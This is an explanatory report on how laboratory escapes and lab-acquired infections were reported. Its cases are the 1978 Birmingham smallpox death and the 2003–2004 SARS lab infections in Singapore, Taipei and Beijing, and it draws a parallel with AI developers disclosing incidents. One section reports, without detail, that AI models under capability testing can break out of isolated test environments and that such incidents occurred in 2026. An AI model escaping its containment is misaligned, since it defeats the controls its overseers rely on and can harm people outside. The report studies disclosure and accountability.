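# How laboratory escapes and laboratory-acquired infections were reported, and what this implies for AI developers' disclosure of incidents

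## What is a laboratory escape, and who has to tell whom?

A laboratory escape is the release of a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease) from a laboratory to people, animals or the environment outside it. Escapes are uncommon. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the wider community and 29 to deaths. The list necessarily omits accidents that nobody reported, but it defines leaks broadly enough to include failures of vaccine manufacture, such as the live poliovirus that Cutter Laboratories of California left in its polio vaccine in 1955.

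Whether anyone reports an accident depends heavily on the originating institution, the laboratory where the accident began. Its staff are usually the first who could know, but its managers usually have the most to lose by reporting it. What they should report, and to whom, depends on the kind of accident. The popular phrase "lab leak" covers several kinds.

### Exposure, infection, escape and near miss

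An exposure is contact with a pathogen that could have caused infection, whether or not it did. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from June 2014. A procedural error at a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have brought staff into contact with live anthrax, but nobody fell ill.

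A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a person catches by working in or being near a laboratory that handles the pathogen. In August 2003 a graduate student in Singapore caught SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome, an often deadly pneumonia) while working on a different virus, because the SARS virus had contaminated the samples. The student infected nobody else. People can also be infected without ever handling the pathogen. The medical photographer who died of smallpox in Birmingham, England, in 1978 only worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory.

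One escape happened in the summer of 2007 at Pirbright, a site in southern England that housed a research institute and a vaccine factory. Foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged waste pipe there. Floodwater and the tyres of construction vehicles carried contaminated mud to nearby farms, where cattle caught the disease.

A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so. The *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), from the World Health Organization (WHO), gives the example of a worker who finds an unlabelled container in a freezer. The worker should assume that the contents are infectious, destroy them safely and report the find, because a procedure has failed even though nobody was harmed.

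Exposures are far more common than infections. The clearest figures come from Canada, where the law requires laboratories to report. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures and 355 events in which nobody had contact with the pathogen. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), which covers one year less, describes nine exposure incidents that led to infection.

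The categories overlap, because a laboratory-acquired infection can become an escape when the infected worker goes home. In Beijing in 2004, a student who had caught SARS in a laboratory infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The number of escapes also depends on the definition. Blacksell and colleagues found 16 between 2000 and 2021, but four of these were "internal", meaning that the pathogen got past a safety barrier without leaving the laboratory. One of the four was the discovery in 2014 of forgotten smallpox vials in a cold store at the US National Institutes of Health. If an escape requires release outside the laboratory, that discovery was a near miss, and the total falls to 12.

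### Biosafety levels

Most countries grade the precautions a laboratory must take by biosafety level (BSL), from 1 to 4. At BSL-1, for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults, hand-washing and ordinary good practice are enough. BSL-2 laboratories, which handle agents such as *Salmonella*, add restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that produces droplets. At BSL-3, for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, air flows inward and the most hazardous work stays inside cabinets. BSL-4 is for the deadliest agents, such as Ebola virus, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets. High levels do not guarantee containment. In 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus escaped from BSL-3 laboratories in Singapore and Beijing and a BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei, and a student infected in Beijing did not work in the BSL-3 laboratory.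 In 2020 WHO stopped basing its guidance on the levels. It said that people had come to match each class of pathogen to a level automatically, although the risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the person performing it. The levels remain in everyday use.

### How news of an accident travels

In principle, each level reports an incident to the one above. A worker who has pricked a finger or spilt a culture tells the laboratory supervisor. The supervisor tells the biosafety officer, who oversees safety for the whole institution, and the institution investigates and keeps a written record. If national law requires it, the institution then notifies a national authority, typically a health ministry or public health agency. The state notifies WHO if the event could spread across borders, and at some stage someone tells the public.

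Reporting can break down at any of these links, beginning with the worker, who may not have noticed anything or may prefer to keep quiet. *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*, a research page from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes laboratories where staff do not report because managers have made them fear reprisals. Sometimes nobody has told the staff how to report. In December 2003 a scientist at a military laboratory in Taiwan found a leaking bag of waste from SARS work, cleaned it up badly because he was in a hurry to travel, and caught the disease. WHO's investigators later found that the laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents.

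Institutions often have no channel for reporting accidents to the national authority. Many countries have no reporting requirement, according to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023). Elsewhere, staff may have to record an accident in the laboratory's ledger, but the record goes no further. News of an accident can also stay within a hierarchy. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, senior officers learned of it, but according to Dhawan and colleagues, neither the defence ministry in Moscow nor the city officials responsible for people living downwind did.

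The International Health Regulations require each state to notify WHO of any event on its territory that may constitute an international public health emergency, whatever its origin, within 24 hours of assessing it. The Regulations don't bind laboratories, which have to report only what their own country's law requires. The amended text of the Regulations accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

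Most laboratory accidents fall well below that threshold. A technician's *Salmonella* infection is not an international emergency, but a government must always notify WHO of even a single case of SARS or smallpox. Under the British government's protocol *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), only the UK Health Security Agency may write to WHO on these matters, and it first gets approval from the health ministry. The protocol sets a 24-hour limit for this too, but the period begins only when a case is confirmed or an assessment is complete, so a slow assessment does not breach this limit.

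WHO generally doesn't share a state's notification with other states until certain conditions are met, such as the disease spreading internationally or the Director-General determining that there is an emergency. It may then also inform the public, the last link in the chain, if information about the event is already circulating and people need an authoritative account. Notification (telling an authority or an affected party) is therefore different from publication (telling everyone), and an institution can notify promptly without ever publishing.

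A hospital doctor, a vet or a journalist may find the accident before anyone in the chain reports it. WHO may act on such outside reports, but it must ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give an initial reply. Outside reporting works best when an accident produces patients or sick animals that outsiders can examine. A near miss produces neither, so if the worker keeps quiet, probably no one else will ever know about it.

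### The five dates

Five dates help establish how long news of an incident was delayed and who was at fault, as well as where it stopped: the dates when the incident happened, was detected, was traced to its origin, was reported to an authority, and became public.

In an invented example, a technician at a university laboratory spins tubes of *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness, in a centrifuge. A sealing ring has cracked, and she breathes in a fine mist without noticing. Weeks later a hospital finds *Brucella* in her blood. She has recently been on holiday, and her doctors blame unpasteurised cheese, a common source. Then a specialist laboratory compares strains and finds that hers matches the university's stock. Her laboratory's director learns of the match that day, worries about the laboratory's licence, and tells the health ministry four weeks later. The ministry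 mentions the case in a report in September.

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Happened: the seal fails and the technician inhales the bacterium | – |
| 14 April | Detected: the hospital finds *Brucella* | 42 |
| 5 May | Traced: the strain matches the laboratory's stock | 21 |
| 2 June | Notified: the director tells the ministry | 28 |
| 20 September | Made public: the ministry's report appears | 110 |

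Nobody knew about the accident for the first 42 days of the 201-day gap, although someone who reads the report in September may well suspect a cover-up. A stricter reporting law would not have shortened those 42 days, because the delay came from late detection. Regular checks of the sealing rings might have prevented the accident, and a standing rule that staff report any fever might have revealed it in March.

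The 21 days up to the strain match count as late recognition. The doctors knew the patient had brucellosis but not where she had caught it. If they had asked about her job, they might have found the source in an afternoon.

Deliberate silence began on 5 May, when the director knew and chose not to tell. It lasted 28 days, about a seventh of the total, and is the part of the delay that deadlines and penalties for late notification can affect. The ministry was responsible for the remaining 110 days. Those days may also count as deliberate silence, or they may be defensible if nobody else was in danger and an announcement would have identified the patient.

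Real accidents seldom have such clear dates, and investigators often have to reconstruct when they happened. At Pirbright, they used genetic analysis to estimate that the escape occurred between 13 and 26 July 2007, and Britain reported the outbreak on 3 August. In Lanzhou, China, a vaccine factory released *Brucella* in its waste gas in late July and August 2019, and the first known cases were found in November. Without evidence that the factory's managers knew sooner, that interval looks like late detection.

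In harder cases, the dates fit two readings. Two other students from the Beijing institute were admitted to hospital in February 2004, but a joint report by WHO and China on that spring's outbreak did not mention them. According to the official account, antibody tests in May revealed that both had had SARS. Dhawan and colleagues conclude from the hospital stays that the infections were known before the tests, and suggest that the institution may have withheld this information. But the admissions prove only that doctors had detected an illness, not that anyone had recognised it as SARS or traced it to a laboratory. Showing that the institute withheld the information would require evidence of what its managers knew that spring, and such evidence is usually in the institute's own files.

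### The parallel with AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable AI models, now study dangerous things in isolation, as laboratories do. Before releasing a model, they try to find out what harm it could do, for instance by having it try to break into computers. They do this in a test environment, an isolated computer system meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside. The isolation can fail, as a laboratory's containment barrier can, and incidents in 2026 began this way during developers' own testing.

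The developer is then in roughly the same position as the director of the invented laboratory. It holds the records of what the model did, so it can usually find out before anyone else that something got out, but customers, investors and regulators may think worse of it for saying so. Its engineers may miss the event for weeks, see odd behaviour but fail to connect it with a test, or understand what happened and keep quiet. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart until somebody establishes the dates. How soon does such a developer tell the people affected, the authorities and the public, and what would make it tell them sooner?

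## How did the 1978 Birmingham smallpox death become public?

The public learned of the accident at the University of Birmingham in two stages. Within a week of the diagnosis, people knew that a woman who worked above a smallpox laboratory had caught the disease. An official report on what had gone wrong in that laboratory leaked more than four months later, and the government did not publish it until July 1980.

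Janet Parker, aged 40, was a medical photographer in the anatomy department of the University of Birmingham's medical school. The microbiology department, on the floor below, ran one of three British laboratories that still held smallpox virus. Its head, Professor Henry Bedson, was an international authority on pox viruses. WHO helped fund his research because it feared that related viruses in animals might one day replace smallpox, which had last occurred naturally in Somalia in October 1977.

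### The illness and the diagnosis

*Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) describes Parker's illness almost day by day. She had a headache and aching muscles on Friday 11 August 1978, but went to work. A rash appeared on the 15th or 16th. Her doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and two days later his partner took the rash for a reaction to the drug. On 24 August a third doctor sent her to hospital, where staff suspected smallpox. That evening they sent samples to the region's designated smallpox laboratory, which Bedson ran, and he found pox virus under the electron microscope.

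The head of the laboratory at fault made the diagnosis himself, and nothing suggests that he held it back. Smallpox was detected late, 13 days after Parker's first symptoms, partly because the laboratory's precautions did not extend to the floor above, where she worked. Everyone on the microbiology floor carried a card telling doctors that they worked near dangerous organisms. Staff on Parker's floor had no such card, so her doctors had no way of knowing. The university had also decided in 1973 to offer smallpox vaccination to the whole medical school, but it let the policy lapse. Parker was last vaccinated in 1966.

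Parker was in an isolation hospital by ten o'clock on the night of her diagnosis, and the laboratory was ordered to close the next day. The health authority traced and vaccinated her close contacts, and more than 300 people went into quarantine. Parker died on 11 September. A hospital spokesman gave the news in a radio interview, LBC/IRN's *Birmingham smallpox outbreak* (1978), and said 260 other people were clear of the disease. Parker's mother caught smallpox but recovered, and there were no further cases.

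Shooter's chronology does not include the date when Britain notified WHO. WHO almost certainly knew by 30 August, when the health secretary, David Ennals, asked Professor R. A. Shooter to investigate with a team that included WHO observers. Time's *Smallpox reappears in Britain* reported that the alert extended to the United States because one of Parker's co-workers had flown to North Dakota on holiday before the diagnosis. The magazine already presumed that the virus had escaped from the laboratory below where Parker worked. Italy and Malta turned away British tourists without vaccination certificates, as a safety inspector recalled in an article quoted in Medical Independent's *On the results of laboratory accidents* (2021).

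The first four of the five dates fall within about a month, apart from the laboratory proof of the virus's origin. The fifth date depends on what counts as public.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July or early August 1978 | Happened: Parker inhales or touches the virus |
| 24 August | Detected: Bedson finds pox virus in her samples |
| 25 August | Traced, provisionally: the laboratory closes as the obvious source; a comparison of strains confirms the link that autumn |
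| 24–25 August | Notified: the area health authority learns of the diagnosis and begins to trace contacts |
| By 30 August | Made public: the case itself |
| 4 January 1979 | Made public: the investigators' findings, through a leak |
| July 1980 | Made public: the findings, officially |

### What the laboratory had told its inspectors

The case could not stay secret once Parker was in an isolation hospital. The laboratory's working practices were much easier to overlook, and two outside bodies had inspected the laboratory without discovering them.

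The investigators could not question Parker or Bedson, who died by suicide on 6 September, aged 49. They relied on Bedson's letters, the laboratory's records and staff members' step-by-step accounts of their procedures. The rules required staff to do all open work with smallpox virus inside a ventilated safety cabinet, in a small inner room. But the cabinet was too cramped, so they sucked fluid off infected cultures on the open bench, sometimes handling 90 dishes in one session. They also wore the same gowns and gloves into the larger outer room to use the centrifuge, incubators and freezer. A researcher who did much of the work said that Bedson had never supervised her when she handled live smallpox virus.

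The amount of work had also tripled by March 1977. In May 1978 Bedson obtained 22 more strains from a London laboratory, and the pace increased again, perhaps tenfold, because his team had to finish its smallpox research by the end of the year.

The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group (DPAG), a panel of experts that advised the health department, was responsible for checking such laboratories in Britain. Bedson was a member. DPAG's inspector spent half a day at the laboratory in February 1976 and reported that it had no airlock, shower or changing room, all of which the national safety code called for. DPAG still recommended approval, relying on Bedson's reputation and on an assurance that a few named people did all the smallpox work under his personal supervision.

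The inspector saw nobody working in the smallpox room, although the laboratory's day book shows that staff did a considerable amount of work there that day. Nobody told the inspector about the tissue cultures, and the inspector did not ask. Approval required the laboratory to seek fresh clearance if its staff, facilities or work changed significantly. Both the staff and the work changed significantly, but the laboratory told neither DPAG nor the department.

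Bedson was more open with WHO about his building than about the work done in it. In March 1978 he wrote that his facilities "in no way match" the standard WHO had set for smallpox laboratories. WHO replied that the expected benefit of the research far exceeded the minimal risk. Its inspectors visited on 4 May and left with "considerable reservations". They criticised the physical facilities and asked for a ban on mouth pipetting (drawing up liquid by sucking on a glass tube), which they had seen someone doing. Bedson answered that this was a lapse involving an ordinary pox virus. The inspectors did not comment on the work on the open bench or on the service ducts that ran up through the building.

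WHO also asked Bedson to assess the risks. He replied on 2 June that they "must be minimal", citing, among other reasons, a progressive decline in the scale of the work, particularly since 1973. The 22 new strains had arrived a week earlier. Shooter's team found the statement surprising and could not support it. Bedson spent little time at the bench after 1975 and may not have known how his staff handled the virus, but he had ordered the strains himself.

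In its next letter, dated 1 August, WHO passed on an inspector's view that the laboratory should meet the standard or give up smallpox work as soon as possible. Bedson found the letter when he came back from holiday on 23 or 24 August, within about a day of diagnosing Parker.

Until then, nobody with the power to close the laboratory had heard of WHO's criticisms. WHO had not told the health department, and Bedson had not told the health department, DPAG or the university. The university committee that oversaw dangerous organisms had not met since February 1977, and Bedson had become its chairman that year. He was also head of his university department and responsible for safety in the smallpox laboratory, so he would have been reporting to himself at nearly every step of the usual chain.

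The department finally learned of the WHO correspondence from a local committee that met on 28 August to look for the source of the infection. Bedson also sat on that committee and answered many of its questions. Its report mentions WHO's letters but also says that the nature of the laboratory's work had not changed for several months. The committee depended on the laboratory's own account, and although it revealed the letters, it missed an important fact about the laboratory's recent work.

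### The 1966 outbreak

The investigators also reviewed a 1966 outbreak of variola minor, a milder form of smallpox, which infected 73 people in the West Midlands and killed none. The first patient was probably a photographer who worked in the same studio and darkroom that Parker later used. He fell ill on 18 February, and a doctor mistook his rash for a drug reaction. Nobody recognised the outbreak as smallpox until April. By then he was back at work and the disease had reached at least its fourth generation of patients.

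Most people assumed that a traveller had brought smallpox in, since it was still common in many countries. On 1 May the regional hospital board told the press that the risk to the public was "quite minute". Shooter's team found no sign that either the university or the city's health officials had held a formal inquiry into the source. The head of the virology department, Professor P. Wildy, worried that his laboratory might be responsible and invited two outside specialists to examine its safety. Both were satisfied, and the city's medical officer of health received a copy of their report. But an observer from the US disease-control agency noted that nobody had checked whether the laboratory's ventilation was connected to that of the anatomy department above it.

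The best evidence was in the laboratory's files. The day book and a note in Bedson's handwriting record that staff infected 30 culture dishes with variola minor on 7 February 1966 and harvested them on the 10th. The photographer fell ill 11 days after the dishes were infected and 8 days after the harvest. Smallpox symptoms usually appear 10 to 12 days after exposure, with a range of 7 to 17. The investigators thought the laboratory had probably infected him, but twelve years later they could not prove it, because no test available in 1978 could tell the relevant strains apart.

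They did not blame the university for failing to inquire. Its methods in 1966 were like those of other laboratories, and experts considered them safe. Wildy's invitation to outsiders also counts against deliberate concealment. But an inquiry might have led someone to examine the ducts or to insist on vaccinating the staff upstairs. When DPAG's inspector came ten years later, nobody mentioned the outbreak.

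### The leak, the prosecution and the delay

The team signed its report on 18 December 1978, less than four months after it started. Three days later, according to Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, Ennals's department sent advance copies to the university, WHO, the Trades Union Congress, the unions directly concerned, laboratories that held the most dangerous pathogens, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law. The department did not yet release the report to the public. The covering letter, which Ennals later read into Hansard (1979), said that he wanted to publish as soon as possible, but that his lawyers had advised him to wait because HSE was about to prosecute the university under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

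The secret lasted two weeks, until a London radio station broadcast Woodley's *Smallpox outbreak* (1979), an item on the aftermath of the leak, on 4 January 1979. A week later, the journal *Nature* printed the WHO inspectors' criticisms, according to Medical Independent.

The most likely source of the leak is the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs (ASTMS), one of the unions that had received a copy. Its general secretary, Clive Jenkins, called for a public inquiry into laboratory safety in another radio interview, LBC/IRN's *Smallpox outbreak* (1979), on 14 January. Two days later an MP asked Ennals on what conditions Jenkins had received the report. This evidence is circumstantial, and several other organisations had copies.

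Parliament's sub judice rule bars MPs from debating matters that are before a court. On 24 January, the MP Bob Cryer complained that a minor prosecution, with a maximum fine of perhaps £400, could stop the Commons from discussing a report that people outside were discussing freely (Hansard, 1979). The Speaker replied that only the House could change the rule.

Birmingham magistrates dismissed the case against the university in late 1979 without making their reasons public, but the report remained unpublished. On 26 June 1980 a new health secretary, Patrick Jenkin, told the Commons that his lawyers had advised him the day before that no legal obstacle to publication remained. He was answering an MP who referred to an "admission of liability" by the university (Hansard, 1980). The phrase suggests that a claim for damages had also delayed publication, although Jenkin did not say so.

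When the report came out in July, 19 months after Ennals received it, Jenkin warned readers in the foreword that the university considered much of it substantially incorrect. The university believed the verdict showed that it had not been at fault in any way.

### How did the virus reach Parker?

Shooter's team was sure the virus had come from the laboratory. A specialist in London found that Parker's virus was indistinguishable from a strain called Abid, which Bedson's staff had been using in late July. Nobody had recorded a smallpox case anywhere since the previous October.

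The team was much less sure how the virus had got upstairs, but thought it had most probably travelled through the air. A service duct ran from the outer room of the laboratory to a room above, where Parker telephoned her suppliers several times a day. The panels over the duct fitted badly, and when the investigators released a harmless tracer in the laboratory, some of it reached the telephone room. Hardly anyone else used that telephone, so this route would also explain why only Parker had fallen ill. The other possibility was contact with a colleague from microbiology, who visited the outer room on most days and left without washing, and who had called on Parker once or twice in the last week of July.

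The report contains some of the best arguments against the duct as the route of infection. The tracer tests showed that air could travel between the rooms, but they could not show that it had carried enough live virus to infect someone. The laboratory's centrifuges released no detectable mist when the team tested them with sealed containers. In 1970 a smallpox patient in a German hospital had infected people on the floors above, apparently through the air, but the investigators knew of no proven case of virus from laboratory cultures spreading that way. They accepted that neither the duct nor the colleague seemed capable of delivering a large dose, unless there had been an accident that nobody noticed or remembered.

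The date the team highlighted also fits poorly with the usual incubation period. On 25 July, Parker placed an unusually large number of orders and staff were working with Abid, but that was 17 days before her first symptoms, the longest incubation period the report gives. The usual 10 to 12 days would put her infection between 30 July and 1 August. Staff used Abid again on 1 August, and Parker was still making frequent calls then, so the timing weakens the case for 25 July more than the case for the duct.

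The prosecution depended on the theory that the virus had come through the ducts, which the university's lawyers attacked at the trial. Mark Pallen, a microbiologist who re-examined the inquiry and the trial in *The Last Days of Smallpox* (2018), also rejects it. Pallen and the defence had an advantage over the investigators, who had put their account together quickly and in private, because each side in court could challenge the other's experts. According to Medical Independent, Mike Griffiths, an HSE inspector who had interviewed Bedson in August 1978, still suggested twenty years later that the virus might have come through the ducts.

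The verdict does not show which of them is right, since magistrates may dismiss a charge simply because the prosecution has failed to prove it. Jenkin also wrote in his foreword that how the infection occurred was unexplained. Even if Pallen is right about the route, the laboratory remains the only plausible source, because the strains match whether or not the virus travelled through the duct.

### What changed, and what the prosecution cost

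In November 1978, while the investigation was still under way, a health minister told the Commons that everything possible was being done to keep such laboratories safe (Hansard, 1978). Although officially unpublished, the report quickly changed that assessment. HSE and DPAG began re-inspecting all 11 laboratories that held the most dangerous human pathogens, and by 8 February 1979 they had placed restrictions on two establishments (Hansard, 1979). One national laboratory, at Colindale in London, agreed to stop its work with these pathogens until it had better safeguards. Ennals stated that by 20 March the last British laboratory with smallpox virus, at St Mary's Hospital in London, was also doing no work with these pathogens (Hansard, 1979).

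The larger change was that controls on dangerous pathogens, which had been voluntary, gained legal force. Until then, DPAG could only advise. The government accepted the substance of Shooter's report and, as a minister explained in a later debate recorded in Hansard, agreed to the change. The Health and Safety (Dangerous Pathogens) Regulations 1981 required laboratories to notify HSE before they kept or handled listed pathogens.

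This would have given DPAG much of the information it lacked about Birmingham, such as who was doing the work and how much of it there was, but it would have done less to reveal accidents. None of the report's 11 formal recommendations would have required a laboratory to report an accident to an outside authority. Elsewhere in the report, the investigators said that laboratories should record every accident, not only injuries. They had learned that in 1977 someone in Bedson's laboratory dropped a tray of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Bedson heard about it, but the department's safety officers did not, and the investigators found no written record.

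The investigators learned this much because people talked to them. Jenkin acknowledged that the university had cooperated fully. But an HSE official sat with the team as an observer, took an active part and signed the report, and HSE then prosecuted the university. Staff at another laboratory might reasonably conclude that it was safer to say less to investigators.

The prosecution also made it harder to publish the official report. Ennals's lawyers were reasonably concerned that a report blaming the university could prejudice its trial. But once the report had leaked, withholding it gave the university little protection, because newspapers could repeat the accusations while readers could not check them against the official text.

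The government could have published the report's recommendations on inspecting and registering laboratories at once and kept back only the chapters on fault until the courts had finished. Those recommendations contained no accusation of an offence, and the government was already acting on them in January 1979. The letter sent with the advance copies had raised the possibility of publishing parts of the report early.

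## How were the SARS laboratory infections of 2003–2004 reported?

In September 2003 Singapore's health ministry published a full report on a SARS infection 15 days after the patient first tested positive, whereas the British government took 19 months to publish the official report on Janet Parker's death. Over the following months, workers at laboratories in Taipei and Beijing also caught SARS. The SARS accidents are unusually easy to compare because they involved one pathogen and happened within eight months of each other.

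In each place, the health authorities told the public within about a day of the first positive test. The cases differed in how long the infection had gone unrecognised by then and in how much of the inquiry the authorities published afterwards. In Beijing, the student who started the spring outbreak was ill for four weeks before anyone diagnosed SARS, and by then the virus had infected seven other people.

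SARS had infected 8,098 people and killed 774 by July 2003, when WHO declared it contained. After that, laboratories were the only remaining source of the form that spread well between people, as Lim, Ng and Tsang point out in *Laboratory Containment of SARS Virus* (2006). A related virus survived in wild animals and probably caused four mild cases in southern China that winter, none of which spread. Investigators with a confirmed case therefore had few possible sources to check. Diagnosis was harder because SARS begins with flu-like symptoms.

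### Singapore

The Singapore patient was a 27-year-old doctoral student at the National University of Singapore who worked on the mosquito-borne West Nile virus. He needed a BSL-3 laboratory, which his university lacked, so he used one at the government's Environmental Health Institute (EHI), which specialised in insect-borne diseases. The Singapore Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency's *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003) explains that during the epidemic EHI had agreed to grow live SARS virus for researchers developing diagnostic kits.

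*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a review of the SARS escapes by Gilles Demaneuf, gives the most detailed account of the student's two visits. Demaneuf belongs to DRASTIC, a group that investigates the origins of the covid-19 virus. Some dates in the review differ from the official ones. The student received 20 minutes of training on the first visit. On the second, on Saturday 23 August 2003, he spent 20 minutes alone in the laboratory, dividing a batch of West Nile virus among vials. Tests later found SARS virus in the vials too.

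His fever began on the evening of 26 August. Over the next week he saw his family doctor, the emergency department of Singapore General Hospital and a practitioner of Chinese medicine. On 3 September he returned to the hospital, still feverish, and the staff admitted him. He told them he had been in a laboratory that handled SARS virus, and they took samples, which tested positive on 8 September. The health ministry announced the result the next day, according to CIDRAP's *Singapore man acquired SARS in government lab, panel says*. Nobody else caught the disease.

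WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) praised the hospital for detecting the case rapidly. That is a little generous, since the student had already been to its emergency department and gone home. He tested positive 13 days after his first symptoms, the same interval as in Parker's case.

A junior health minister told reporters that Singapore's government had started an internal review but also wanted an external one, according to Arab News' *Singapore Labs Investigated in Mystery SARS Case*. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) states that the foreign members of an 11-person panel began work on 15 September. Antony Della-Porta, an Australian biosafety expert from WHO, chaired the panel. Three other members came from abroad, two of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

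Two of the seven local members worked for institutions the panel was to inspect, the General Hospital and a defence research organisation. This was a smaller conflict of interest than Bedson's seat on the Birmingham committee, because nobody on the panel came from EHI and the four foreign members carried out the visits and interviews themselves.

*Biosafety and SARS Incident in Singapore September 2003* (Della-Porta, Chew and colleagues, 2003) considered three ways the student could have caught SARS. He might have carried the virus since the epidemic, but his antibodies appeared only during this illness. Someone might have infected him recently, but the one colleague who had been unwell had different symptoms and no SARS antibodies. The remaining possibility was the laboratory, where he had worked three and a half days before his fever. CDC's *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source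 of SARS-CoV Infection* reported that the virus from his body was nearly identical to EHI's strain and that mutation could account for the few differences.

The panel openly acknowledged the gaps in its evidence. EHI's records were so poor that the panel could not tell whether anyone had live SARS virus in the room on 23 August, although it knew the virus had been there two days earlier. Nobody ever established how the virus got into the West Nile samples.

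The panel also inspected laboratories outside EHI. At the General Hospital, BSL-2 and BSL-3 work shared the same space because of renovations. The university's laboratories were cramped, and the panel thought its scientists and students needed to develop a culture of safety. Only the defence laboratory had no significant problems.

Singapore's Ministry of Health released all of this on 23 September in *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003), when the country was about to open many new BSL-3 laboratories. The same day, EHI's parent ministry accepted the findings and said the institute would stop all BSL-3 work until it had acted on them. The environment minister later apologised to the public, according to Demaneuf. Doctors and officials also described the case in a medical journal article, Lim, Kurup and colleagues' *Laboratory-acquired severe acute respiratory syndrome*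 (2004).

The panel wanted a national law with mandatory safety codes, yearly certification of laboratories and a system for tracking imported microbes. Parliament passed the Biological Agents and Toxins Act in 2005, and according to Demaneuf, Singapore also set up an accreditation system and rewards for outstanding safety practice. None of the panel's 20 numbered recommendations dealt with reporting accidents or sick staff, and Shooter's formal recommendations had also left out accident reports. In both cases the investigators concentrated on preventing another accident, perhaps because news of the one they were investigating had come out quickly through a hospital.

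### Taipei

The second patient was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel surnamed Chan, who studied SARS in Taiwan's only BSL-4 laboratory, at the National Defense University's Institute of Preventive Medicine. He had found a leaking bag of waste and cleaned it up in a hurry.

Chan was alone, and he could not reach the spill with the sealed chamber's built-in gloves. According to Demaneuf, Chan opened the chamber, put his head inside, sprayed the spill with alcohol and wiped it up ten minutes later. The proper method, hydrogen peroxide vapour, takes several hours. He had lost his access card and was using a borrowed one, so the institute had no record that he had been in the laboratory. Officials dated the accident to 5 December 2003.

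Two days later he flew to Singapore with six colleagues. He visited a defence research institute there, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *New Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) Case In Taiwan* (2003). He returned on 10 December and developed a fever that evening.

Soon afterwards Chan told the university's clinic that he had influenza. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he mentioned the spill. He then stayed away from work for six days, and nobody checked on him. When WHO's investigators asked why the university had not followed up a SARS researcher with a respiratory illness, its senior managers could not explain it.

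Taiwan's health department implied that Chan did not suspect he had SARS. According to its press release, reproduced in CDC's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) in Taiwan* (2003), he thought his symptoms resembled flu until he developed diarrhoea. His father, however, told a television channel that Chan had known early on that he might have SARS. He said Chan had wanted to die at home because he feared bringing shame on his laboratory and his country, and had agreed to go to hospital only when his father threatened suicide.

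Chan had quarantined himself at home, according to the WHO statement in UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*. People with ordinary flu seldom do that, so this evidence fits the father's version better, and at least some of the six days look like deliberate silence. But the employer knew that Chan was ill and what he worked on, so it could have ended the delay with a telephone call.

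The authorities acted quickly once Chan reached hospital on the evening of 16 December. Doctors suspected SARS as soon as they saw pneumonia on his chest X-ray. The Taipei Times (2003) reported that the hospital had a positive result at 2:30 the next morning and that Taiwan's disease-control centre confirmed it within hours. The health department announced the case that day. The disease-control centre notified WHO and the members of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Singapore also learned of the case that day and ordered home quarantine for 70 people who had met Chan on 9 and 10 December, though he infected nobody.

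Taiwan is not a member of WHO, which treats it as part of China, so Taiwanese officials could not use the usual channel between member states and WHO, but they reported the case to WHO anyway. In its public statement, WHO avoided mentioning a government and said that "local health specialists" in Taipei had discussed the case with it. Pincock's *SARS case in lab worker* reports that WHO also recommended that one of its own reference laboratories confirm the tests.

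Taiwan was not a WHO member, but this doesn't seem to have delayed notification. The International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so even member states had no treaty obligation to notify WHO of a SARS case. Custom and the recent experience of the epidemic prompted all three notifications.

In January 2004 Della-Porta led a three-person WHO team to Taiwan, where they also visited five BSL-3 laboratories. Demaneuf cites a report on the infection, dated 7 January and once available online, that described the spill in detail. By then the authorities had closed Chan's laboratory and suspended all work with SARS cultures in Taiwan. The science council, which funded the research, barred Chan from applying for further grants. Demaneuf does not record any penalty for the institute's managers, who had failed to follow up his illness.

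### Beijing

The third accident happened at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (Chinese CDC). It is the only one of the three in which the infection spread beyond the laboratory's own workers. Beijing health officials Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006) give the fullest account with dates in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*.

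A 26-year-old graduate student surnamed Song worked at the institute from 7 to 22 March 2004, on a different respiratory virus. She fell ill on 25 March while at home in Anhui province, took a train back to Beijing and entered hospital on 29 March with pneumonia. On 2 April she and her mother took a train back to Anhui. By then she had infected a nurse in Beijing, and her mother fell ill on 8 April.

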